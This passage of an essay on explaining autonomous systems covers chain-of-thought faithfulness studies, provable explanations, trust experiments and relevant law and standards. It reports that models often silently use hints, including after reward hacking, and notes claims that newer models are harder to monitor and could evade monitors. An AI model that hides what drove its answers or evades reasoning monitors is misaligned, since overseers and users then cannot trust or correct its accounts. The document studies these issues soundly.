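In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often such reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion, the model's own earlier answer, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a note that the model had obtained the answer without authorisation. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning would mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude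 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in only 25% of these cases and that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 39%. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, so people can't take detail as a sign of honesty. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints learned to use them but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

By 2026 Young had tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 publicly downloadable models, which acknowledged using the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method and family predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged following their own earlier answers least often, 35.5% of the time. These rates depend partly on how the reasoning is judged. Three automated methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the 50-point gap between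 the highest and lowest rates is too large to dismiss.

In a companion paper, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the models' reasoning with the answers that users see. He looked at 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint:

| Where the hint is mentioned | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
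| Neither | 11.8% |

Young detected mentions by searching for words such as "professor" and "source", which can miss a paraphrase or match by accident. Even so, the pattern matters for the ward. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model with the best score in the first study, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not its answer in 92.5% of cases. If a hospital used that model, families would normally see only the answer and miss its most honest explanations.

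Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Any short account of a large computation leaves things out, but what it includes may still be accurate. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with an ellipsis. If the model's answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. In many settings, more than 20% of the failed cases passed this second test, and for one model and type of hint, 60% did.

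They also had models answer the same question repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. More attempts made little difference for hints in the metadata or visual marks.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is false. But the daughter gets one explanation, not 16, and it may leave out the reason that decided whether the robot stayed. If the robot tells her that her father was breathing steadily but not that it left to recharge, its explanation could be entirely true and still mislead her.

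Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. This happened up to 13% of the time for models in commercial use, but 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning models gave for opposite answers was almost as similar as the reasoning they gave for matching ones. GPT-4o was the only model tested whose reasoning changed significantly along with its answer.

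Researchers have since begun to test individual steps. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activity at the exact words of one step. Suppose a model reasons that a monument is in Paris and concludes that it is in France. Researchers replace the activity at that step with activity from a version where the step names Rome. If the answer changes to Italy, it depended on that step. In a comparison of two models, the more capable one showed this dependence more consistently, while the weaker one's stated steps stopped affecting its answers as the tasks got harder.

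A likely explanation is that a model has to use its written steps when it can't solve the problem without them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. Otherwise it can be "performative", meaning the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. This is reassuring for long calculations but less so for the ward, where a model could decide whether to answer a call without writing anything down, so its written reasons might have played no part in the decision.

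More capable models can also be harder to check. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI says the model is substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6. OpenAI adds that the evidence such models could evade its monitors comes largely from tests in which it told them to try.

### Explanations that come with a proof

For some learned systems, a verifier can prove that an explanation is correct. The explanation is a set of features that suffice for the decision, which means that the decision would have been the same whatever values the other features had taken. Write f for the decision program, x for the actual input and S for the set of features. Then S suffices if

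f(y) = f(x) for every possible input y that matches x on all the features in S.

The set of all the features always suffices, so researchers look for a minimal set, from which they can't remove anything.

Suppose a small network has learned to rate calls by three yes-or-no features, each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no. F is whether a sensor has detected a fall, D is whether the caller sounds distressed, and N is whether it is night. The network rates a call as urgent if

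3F + 2D + N ≥ 3.

The father calls in the afternoon. He sounds distressed but hasn't fallen, so F = 0, D = 1 and N = 0. The score is 2, and the network rates his call as not urgent. To find a minimal explanation, the verifier starts with all three features and tries to remove them one at a time:

1. Remove D. With F = 0 and N = 0, the score is either 0 or 2, so the call is never urgent. The verifier can leave D out.
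2. Remove F as well. With only N = 0 fixed, a fall would bring the score to at least 3, so F has to stay.
3. Remove N instead. With only F = 0 fixed, a distressed call at night would score 3, so N has to stay.

The proved explanation is that the father hadn't fallen and it was daytime. His distress made no difference to the result. An after-the-event explanation might have been that he didn't sound distressed enough, which is plausible but false. Here the explanation itself has been verified, so the daughter doesn't have to trust the software that produced it.

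A proof doesn't prevent selective explanation, though. Suppose the father had sounded calm, so that all three features were 0. "No fall and daytime" would still be a minimal explanation, but so would "no fall and a calm voice", because the score would then be at most 1. A manufacturer could always show families the second one, which sounds better. Families who saw only that one wouldn't learn that the robot never treats a daytime call as urgent unless there has been a fall. To prevent this, a hospital could require the manufacturer to give every minimal explanation, or let families choose which features to ask about.

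The main limit is scale, as it is when engineers verify neural networks. Oh cites proofs that finding explanations both readable and faithful is typically NP-hard or worse, so the running time of any known method may grow very rapidly with the size of the model. Proved explanations are therefore realistic for decision trees and small networks, but not for large language models.

The features also have to mean something to people. A proof that 3,000 particular pixels suffice for a decision would be no use to a family. Because the proof covers every combination of values, including ones that never occur, it may also include features that make no difference in practice.

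### Checking a robot made of several parts

A care robot might use a BDI agent to choose its actions, a neural network to judge how urgent a call is, and a language model to talk to families. In 2026 a hospital could check the agent's explanations against its log, if the log was complete. It could also check why the network rated a call as not urgent, if the network was small enough for a proof or a decision tree had replaced it. For a larger network, engineers could replay altered recordings to test particular explanations, but they could not be sure they had found every cause.

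The language model would do least harm if it only put the log into plain words. It might still make mistakes, but staff could check its account against the log. If the language model chose the robot's actions itself, staff would have no such record to check its explanations against. They could run experiments to measure how often its explanations were accurate, but they couldn't confirm that the one it gave the daughter this morning was.

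## What experiments show about explanations and trust

People may draw the wrong conclusion from a care robot's explanation even when it is accurate. Kästner and colleagues think explanations don't always make people trust a system more, although much of the research on explainable AI assumes that they do. They give three reasons. People who already trust a system completely can't trust it more. People who can't follow an explanation, or can't use it to judge the system, have no reason to change their minds. And an explanation may reveal a fault, such as a broken battery gauge, that should make people trust the system less.

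### Calibration

An experiment that measures only whether trust went up can't show whether the explanation was any good. It also has to show whether people trust the system when it deserves trust and withhold trust when it doesn't. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, describe trust calibration as using the available information to learn how trustworthy a system is and adjusting one's trust to match. There are four possible cases, and Kästner and colleagues give examples of the two that go wrong:

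| | The person trusts it | The person doesn't trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable system | Trust fits the system | Failed trust: an elderly driver ignores a navigation system that works very well |
| Unreliable system | Unwarranted trust: a judge relies on a racist system for assessing defendants | Distrust fits the system |

One simple measure of calibration is the share of a system's right decisions that people accept, minus the share of its wrong decisions that they accept. Suppose families accept 80% of a robot's right decisions and 50% of its wrong ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. If explanations raise both figures to 90%, the families trust the robot more but can no longer tell its right decisions from its wrong ones.

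### The pooled results

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which means that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call the effect moderate in the abstract but, more accurately, weak in the main text. Results varied widely, and about 78% of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Sixty of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, so the correlation is mostly about how much people felt they trusted a system.

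Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments on how well people make decisions. People who had an AI's advice with explanations did about half a standard deviation better than people who had no help, but most of that benefit came from the advice. In an analysis of about 7,700 participants, adding explanations to the advice improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outperform one with only the advice about 53% of the time.

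Even this may overstate the benefit, because weaker studies found larger effects. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The benefit was 0.28 in high-risk studies but only 0.05 in low-risk studies, too small to distinguish from zero.

A correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. Explanations therefore seem to increase trust several times more than they improve decisions. This comparison is rough, because the two analyses cover different studies and Haag's covers only tasks with right and wrong answers. Still, it is a reason to worry that some of the extra trust is unwarranted.

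### Accepting wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out a flaw in earlier experiments that seemed to show that explanations help. The AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the participants, and more accurate alone than when working with them, so anything that made participants agree with the AI would have improved their scores, whether or not they understood the explanations.

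They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online, and those who passed a screening test judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its level of confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that most influenced the AI's recommendation.

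On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of its choice were right 88% of the time. Explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The same happened with the logic questions. With the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because people could easily spot its mistakes there.

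Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with these uncertain recommendations less often, but their final answers were no more accurate, perhaps because they doubted the AI's answer but couldn't work out a better one.

A newer experiment concerns people who can't check the answer at all, which is closer to the daughter's position. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates a language model's answers to eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong. The participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw different information with the answers. The figures for wrong answers below follow from the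 accuracy rates that Palod and colleagues report:

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 13 |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% | 17 |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 21 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 21 |

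Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative. Their figures only partly support this. An argument that the answer was right made people accept more wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of right answers by more. The people who saw no explanation were the worst at telling right answers from wrong ones. With about 200 judgements in each group, chance could account for much of the difference.

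Only arguments for and against noticeably reduced acceptance of wrong answers. On the ward, for example, the robot might say that it left because its battery was low, but that the father's call was unusually long and might have been urgent.

Which kind of explanation works best depends on how often the machine is right. If 95% of its answers were right, and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, those who saw a one-sided argument would judge 73% of the answers correctly, compared with 67% for those who saw both sides. But people who accepted every answer without seeing an explanation would be correct 95% of the time. For a very reliable machine, knowing its record could be more useful than any of these explanations.

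### Explanations with no content

In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone else go first. When that person had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if they were given no reason, 94% if the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect with a phone app that recommended meals. They asked 30 people to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, but the app recommended salad for lunch. One group got no explanations, another got real ones, and a third got empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

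Only two of the ten people given no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten given empty explanations and all ten given real ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. With groups this small, a split at least as uneven as none against four would happen about 9% of the time even if empty explanations had no effect on the choice of lunch.

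Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a larger experiment in which 189 people chose the best age for someone to claim a US state pension. During practice, a third of them got useful explanations, for instance that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments. Another third were told only that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The rest got no explanation.

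In a test afterwards, people who received useful explanations were wrong by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 years for those who received empty ones and 2.9 for those who received none. Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI. People who did well also rated the explanations as more helpful, whichever kind they had seen. Shymanski and colleagues measured satisfaction, not trust, but questionnaires about trust may well have the same weakness.

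Shymanski and colleagues describe a study by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. People may also pay more attention when more is at stake than in a decision about lunch. A hospital still shouldn't take families' satisfaction as evidence that its robot's explanations are good, because many families might be satisfied with "The robot left because its program selected another task."

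### Explanations people can check

Some explanations help people calibrate their trust. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes three studies of people hunting for mushrooms with an AI's help, where mistakes can be dangerous. Visual explanations led to more appropriate trust and better decisions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answering questions could switch to an AI's answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, while the AI's stated confidence was a weak predictor of when people switched.

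These explanations have an advantage over a general argument because people can compare them with something they can see. The daughter can likewise compare the robot's report of its battery level with the charging station's display, if the display is visible to her.

The form of an explanation matters too. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations of what would have changed an AI's decision. Some gave a single value, as if the robot had said, "I would have stayed if my battery had been at 12%." Others gave a range, as if it had said, "I would have stayed with any charge above 10%." Only the ranges made people rely on the AI significantly more than they did with no explanation, and this effect disappeared when the experimenters hid important information about the cases. That matters for a care robot, which may have to withhold information about the other rooms to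 protect patients' privacy.

People may not check an AI's claims even when they can. In a fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), people could read the AI's explanation, the underlying evidence or both. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Both correlations are small, and they don't show whether trust discouraged checking or checking reduced trust.

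The same experiment shows how loosely researchers use the word "trust". *Show me the evidence*, published in January, calls the questionnaire score "subjective trust". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), published in November, gives the same figures but interprets the score as "subjective reliance". Philosophers who define trust as reliance plus something else would say these are different things.

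Explanations can also make people trust a good system too little. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared text classifiers that were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. Explanations never increased reported trust, and they reduced it for the most accurate classifier. Some of them accurately showed that this classifier relied on statistical patterns in the words, which may have looked foolish to people who expected it to reason as they did. No explanation persuaded people to trust the classifier that was nearly always wrong. Seeing how well a system performs may affect people's trust more than any explanation does.

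### Machines that act by themselves

In most of these experiments, an AI gave advice that people could reject. The daughter sees the robot leave before she hears any explanation, so she can only decide what to do next. Explanations might affect her differently, but there is less evidence about cases like hers.

*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) tested explanations of why a robot chose one action over another. People had more trust in explanations that described how the action helped the robot reach its destination. Adding two other kinds of justification made the explanation less effective. A care robot that gives the fullest possible account of a decision may therefore reassure people less.

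Omeiza and colleagues cite several experiments in which explanations influenced people's trust in automated vehicles. They also stress that trust develops over time. It can break down when a vehicle fails often without explaining why, and is then difficult to restore. A 20-minute experiment can't show whether explanations would prevent this loss of trust over months of driving, or whether families would eventually stop listening to a care robot that repeatedly reports a low battery.

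### What people say they want

Public opinion surveys avoid some of these problems, because researchers can ask about machines that nobody has built yet. For *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Nussberger, Luo and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, they described 20 uses of AI and asked how important it was that the AI be explainable, even if it performed accurately. The typical answer was 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Whether the AI decided for itself or only advised a person made no significant difference.

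People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines. The hospital with one course of a drug and several patients who need it meets both conditions, so these answers seem to support giving reasons to the patients it refuses.

But the answers changed when people had to give up accuracy to get explanations. Nussberger and colleagues gave a representative sample of 1,344 Americans a slider that ran from a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain to a completely explainable AI that was never accurate. On average, people preferred the accurate end. They leaned slightly further towards it when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions that had made them value explanations more.

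The slider probably exaggerates this preference, because an accurate AI may still be worth having if it can't explain itself, whereas one that is never accurate is useless however well it explains itself. The instructions also defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge may have made it more attractive. It might be fairer to ask whether people would accept a robot that makes two mistakes in 10,000 calls instead of one if it could explain all of its decisions.

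People who have longer to think may give more varied answers. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. The juries favoured accuracy in healthcare. In other areas they valued explanations at least as much, partly because people could learn from them and improve their prospects. That reason is close to Vredenburgh's argument that people need to know the rules to plan around them.

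The survey and jury results are evidence against the claim that the public won't accept accurate systems without explanations, but they can't settle whether the hospital owes a patient its reasons. Even if most people prefer an accurate system before they know whether it will refuse them treatment, they might be wrong to think that the hospital owes no explanation to those it refuses.

### Felt trust and justified trust

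Kästner and colleagues leave the question of whether someone's trust is justified to epistemology, because psychology can show only whether the person feels justified. Experiments can still test the factual assumptions behind the philosophical arguments. Baum and colleagues' case for explanation depends on explanations helping observers distinguish reasonable mistakes from defects. If observers accept both equally often after hearing the robot's reasons, explanations aren't helping them make that distinction. If an empty explanation increases their trust as much as a full one, the content of the full one probably wasn't their reason for trusting the robot.

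Trust can also be well calibrated without being justified. If the newer robots on the ward happened to be the reliable ones, a family that trusted only the newer ones, because it liked their colour, would be perfectly calibrated. An explanation that doesn't help most families may still justify a technician's trust, because the technician knows what to compare it with.

### The missing comparison

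No published experiment appears to have compared the effect of showing people a proof, a certificate or a safety record with the effect of showing them an explanation. The closest is probably an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations added nothing beyond a statement of the AI's confidence. Unlike a certificate or a safety record, though, a confidence score applies only to a single answer and not to the system as a whole.

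A suitable experiment could use recordings of a simulated ward robot. Half the participants would watch a sound robot, and the other half would watch one with a broken battery gauge. Each time the robot left a patient, they would choose whether to let it carry on or pay a small fee to call a technician, and they would earn money for choosing correctly. All of them could see the battery level on the charging station's display. They would also receive one of the following:

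- no further information
- a certificate that engineers had proved the decision program always follows the ward's rules, given its beliefs
- a record of 30,000 calls answered by robots of the same type without a serious mistake
- an explanation from the robot's log after each departure
- both the certificate and the explanations
- an official-looking seal that certifies nothing, or an explanation with no content

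The certificate and the record would be true whichever robot people watched, because neither covers the robot's gauge. The researchers would measure how much more often people let the sound robot continue than the faulty one, and compare this difference between groups.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that each person makes one decision and about half of them let the robot carry on. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in the gap between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

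(1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.25 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 780

people watching each robot in each group. They could manage with fewer if each person made several decisions.

The certificate does rule out errors in the decision program, so people who understood it could reasonably become more willing to rely on both robots. But if they still trusted the faulty robot after its gauge and the charging station had plainly disagreed, they would be treating a proof about the program as a guarantee of the whole machine. The explanations would pass a similar test only if they made people call the technician more often for the faulty robot and no more often for the sound one.

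## What standards and law require

Standards and laws usually require organisations that build or use autonomous systems to provide both proof and explanation, but to different people at different times. Certifiers examine evidence about a system before it goes into service, users may get explanations while it is working, and investigators read its records after an accident.

### IEEE 7001

The clearest division of this kind is in IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard on transparency published by the engineering body IEEE. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which covers everything from care robots to loan software. It distinguishes five groups:

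| Group | What the group receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Instructions and, at higher levels, answers to their questions | Before and during use |
| Bystanders and the public | Notice that they are dealing with a machine, then warnings and details of the data it collects | When they meet it |
| Safety certifiers | A technical specification and evidence of verification and validation | Before it enters service |
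| Accident investigators | A record of events and, ideally, of the machine's decision process | After an accident |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | The other groups' information, plus evidence of how carefully the company works | During an inquiry, court case or insurance claim |

Each group has its own scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5. The test for each level is whether the machine or its documentation demonstrably has a certain feature. Level 1 is roughly what a well-designed system already offered in 2021, while some of the higher levels depended on unfinished research. For the users of a robot, the levels are:

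1. A manual gives general principles and examples of how the robot will behave.
2. Interactive training lets users rehearse situations in advance.
3. The robot explains its latest action when someone asks.
4. It answers hypothetical questions, such as what it would do if the user fell down.
5. It explains itself continuously and adapts to what the user needs to know.

At the lowest level, certifiers receive documents. At higher levels, they may need the source code and everything required to repeat the verification, including details of the training data if the system learns.

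Because the scales are separate, a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. A ward robot with a thoroughly verified program and no way of answering questions could score 5 for certifiers and 1 for users. A hospital could use the standard to write required levels for both groups into its contract, but it would have to decide which levels it needed.

The draft also says that information counts as transparency only if it is honest and relevant to the causes of what the machine did. A robot would therefore not comply if it gave the patient's daughter a good reason that had played no part in its decision. But it is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a robot has a "why" button than to confirm that its answers are true, especially if a large neural network generates them.

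### What certifiers need to know

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's decision that a system complies with regulations. It describes this as a legal assessment, not a scientific one. Standards, usually written by panels of experts, describe how manufacturers can show compliance.

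Certifiers sometimes need to know both what a machine did and why. Fisher and colleagues give the example of two cars that break the speed limit. One has a false belief about the limit, and the other believes that speeding briefly is the only way to avoid a crash. The first car needs better information. Whether the second has done anything wrong depends on the country. Fisher and colleagues note that German law at the time did not allow drivers to speed even to save a life.

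They also suggest that a safety-critical system may need to explain its operation to regulators more than it needs to explain single acts to users. An explanation for regulators covers how the system makes decisions in general, so engineers can prepare it in advance and the machine doesn't have to produce it. A verified property provides something similar. For example, engineers can prove that a small decision program satisfies the property "The car never speeds unless it believes that this is the only way to avoid a crash", and a regulator can read this as an explanation of the car's policy.

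Finding a rule to verify the system against is the harder problem. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications for verification tools to check, and that most standards said little about autonomy. Researchers have made some progress with simple physical limits. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a simulated warehouse in which a monitor checks the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker, using limits that researchers derived from standards for robots that work alongside people.

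Ethical standards are much less developed. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) observed that standards existed for correct driving, but that ethical standards for driving decisions did not exist or were only just emerging. Hospital wards have a similar gap. Personal care robots have had a safety standard, ISO 13482, since 2014, but it doesn't set priorities among patients who need a robot's time. Engineers can prove that a robot follows a code of ethics, but certifiers have no official code to compare that code with.

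Chance and colleagues consider evidence of correct functioning essential, but recommend supporting it with explanations of the system's decisions. They are not describing current rules. Some developers already design for both. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes DAISY, a prototype that helps hospital staff in York and Scarborough assess emergency patients. DAISY applies rules that clinicians specified, and its developers designed it so that its decision process can be examined and verified. It suggests diagnoses and tests, and a clinician makes the final judgement.

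### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", a flight recorder that would log the robot's sensor data and the control processes that acted on them. On the ward, the box might show that the gauge read 8%, that the program treated the reading as correct, and which rule then sent the robot to charge.

Bremner and colleagues, who built such a recorder into their Asimov robot, argue that people need both the raw data and a way to follow the reasoning from the data to the decision. This is one reason they wrote the robot's ethics as explicit rules. They also want outsiders to have access to the data, and think the value of outside scrutiny outweighs companies' fear of liability. Some partly automated cars already had recorders, but their makers let only their own experts read the data.

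A recorder that doesn't capture a system's reasoning can leave investigators unable to tell why it failed. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, driverless cars carried simple event recorders that showed what had gone wrong but not why. In many cases, investigators had the data only because the companies chose to share it.

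### Aircraft

Aviation has gone furthest in accepting proofs. Manufacturers generally show that airliner software is fit for use by following DO-178C, an industry standard that American and European regulators recognise. Its supplement, DO-333, lets them replace some tests with formal proofs. They must show that their proof method never passes a faulty program, justify every assumption, and still run some tests on the kind of computer the aircraft will carry. Airbus has used proofs instead of tests for some small units of its flight software since the A380.

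Under DO-178C, engineers must be able to trace the code to the requirements it serves. This doesn't work for a neural network, because no single number inside it serves an identifiable requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed separate guidance for learned components, and published a second issue in March 2024. Under this guidance, developers have to justify their choice of data, control the training process, and show that the component will perform well on inputs it hasn't seen.

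EASA's guidance distinguishes two kinds of explainability. One is for developers, regulators and accident investigators, who can study the explanations without time pressure. The other is for pilots and other people who work with the system, who need explanations during the flight, with the right amount of detail and in time to act on them. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team, and postpones guidance on machines that act without human oversight.

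In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal rules for trustworthy AI. The requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, apply to aircraft only indirectly. The European Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this duty to more kinds of aviation rule.

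### Road vehicles

Regulators of driverless cars rely less on proofs, because nobody can specify everything that might happen on a road. They increasingly expect a safety case, a structured argument of the kind Waymo uses before deployment. UL 4600, a standard listed by Chance and colleagues, guides developers of fully automated vehicles in writing a safety case. The evidence can include a proof about the car's decision program, alongside simulations, track tests and driving records.

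In early 2026 a United Nations working party approved draft global rules for automated driving that would require manufacturers to present a safety case, submit their safety management to an audit, and monitor and report on their vehicles in service. An earlier UN regulation, No. 157, covers cars that can keep themselves in lane on motorways. It requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. The log includes some causes, such as the driver taking hold of the wheel, but it doesn't have to include how the system interpreted the traffic around it.

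None of this explains a particular manoeuvre to passengers or cyclists. They depend on regulators to examine the evidence, and the regulators depend on the company to provide it.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

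Engineers who investigated for Cruise found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had failed to keep track of the woman. Moving out of traffic would have been reasonable after a minor side impact, so the choice made sense given that classification. If engineers had proved that the decision program always responded to a side impact by pulling over, the program's behaviour that night would have been consistent with their proof.

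When Cruise staff met regulators the next day, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its response. The staff at the meetings tried to inform regulators by playing a video, but poor internet connections interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to the federal road safety agency.

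California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because officials concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024, it agreed to pay the federal agency $1.5 million, admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report, and accepted a further fine of $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December, citing the cost and growing competition, so the incomplete account was not the only reason the business ended. Losing the permits did far more damage than the fines.

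Better recording equipment would not have prevented this, because Cruise had the video and knew what it showed. The regulators needed either their own access to the data, as Bremner and colleagues recommend for robots, or a strong reason to expect a full account. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes the second approach by making it a crime for companies to withhold safety information about their vehicles or give false information. It also gives officials powers to investigate. The government plans to bring the Act fully into operation in 2027.

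An accurate account of the crash also helped engineers. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision like this one.

### A refused phone contract

When a machine's decision denies someone a benefit, European law focuses more on the person affected. The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer, called CK in the judgment, asked how the firm had assessed her.

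Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. The phone company had refused her because of a different assessment, so the explanation she received didn't account for the refusal.

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision that significantly affects them is based solely on automated processing of their personal data. In February 2025, the Court held that this is a genuine right to an explanation. Its main purpose is to let people give their view of the decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without knowing the reasons. This resembles the moral argument that people need explanations to defend their interests.

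The organisation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a form the person can understand. It can't refuse because the calculation is too complicated. Providing an algorithm or a detailed list of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that in a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

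Suppose the hospital with one course of a drug and several patients relied on this law. It could not answer the father's request by sending him a proof that its system follows the allocation rules, since he would not learn from it how the system had used his data. It might satisfy the Court by telling him that he would have received the drug if his last scan had been more recent. The Court's ruling therefore gives him an explanation of the decision but not necessarily a justification, because he would know what to change or dispute but not why the hospital thinks the date of a scan should matter.

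CK also wanted to know whether the explanation was true. An expert in Vienna had said that to check this she would need the formula, the value she received for each factor, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. Dun & Bradstreet objected that this would reveal trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company making such an objection must give the disputed material to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that Austria could not have a general rule that trade secrets always come first. The person therefore gets a short explanation, and the authority or court can examine the evidence behind it.

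The right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Having a doctor sign each refusal doesn't necessarily exempt a hospital, because the Court held in *SCHUFA* (2023), another case about credit scores, that an automated score can itself count as the decision if someone else draws strongly on it. But if the doctor really weighs the case and sometimes overrules the system, the father may need to rely on a different law.

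### Article 86 and its dates

Article 86 of the AI Act, as given on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so a person can be involved in making them. It applies if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The duty to explain falls on the organisation, not the system.

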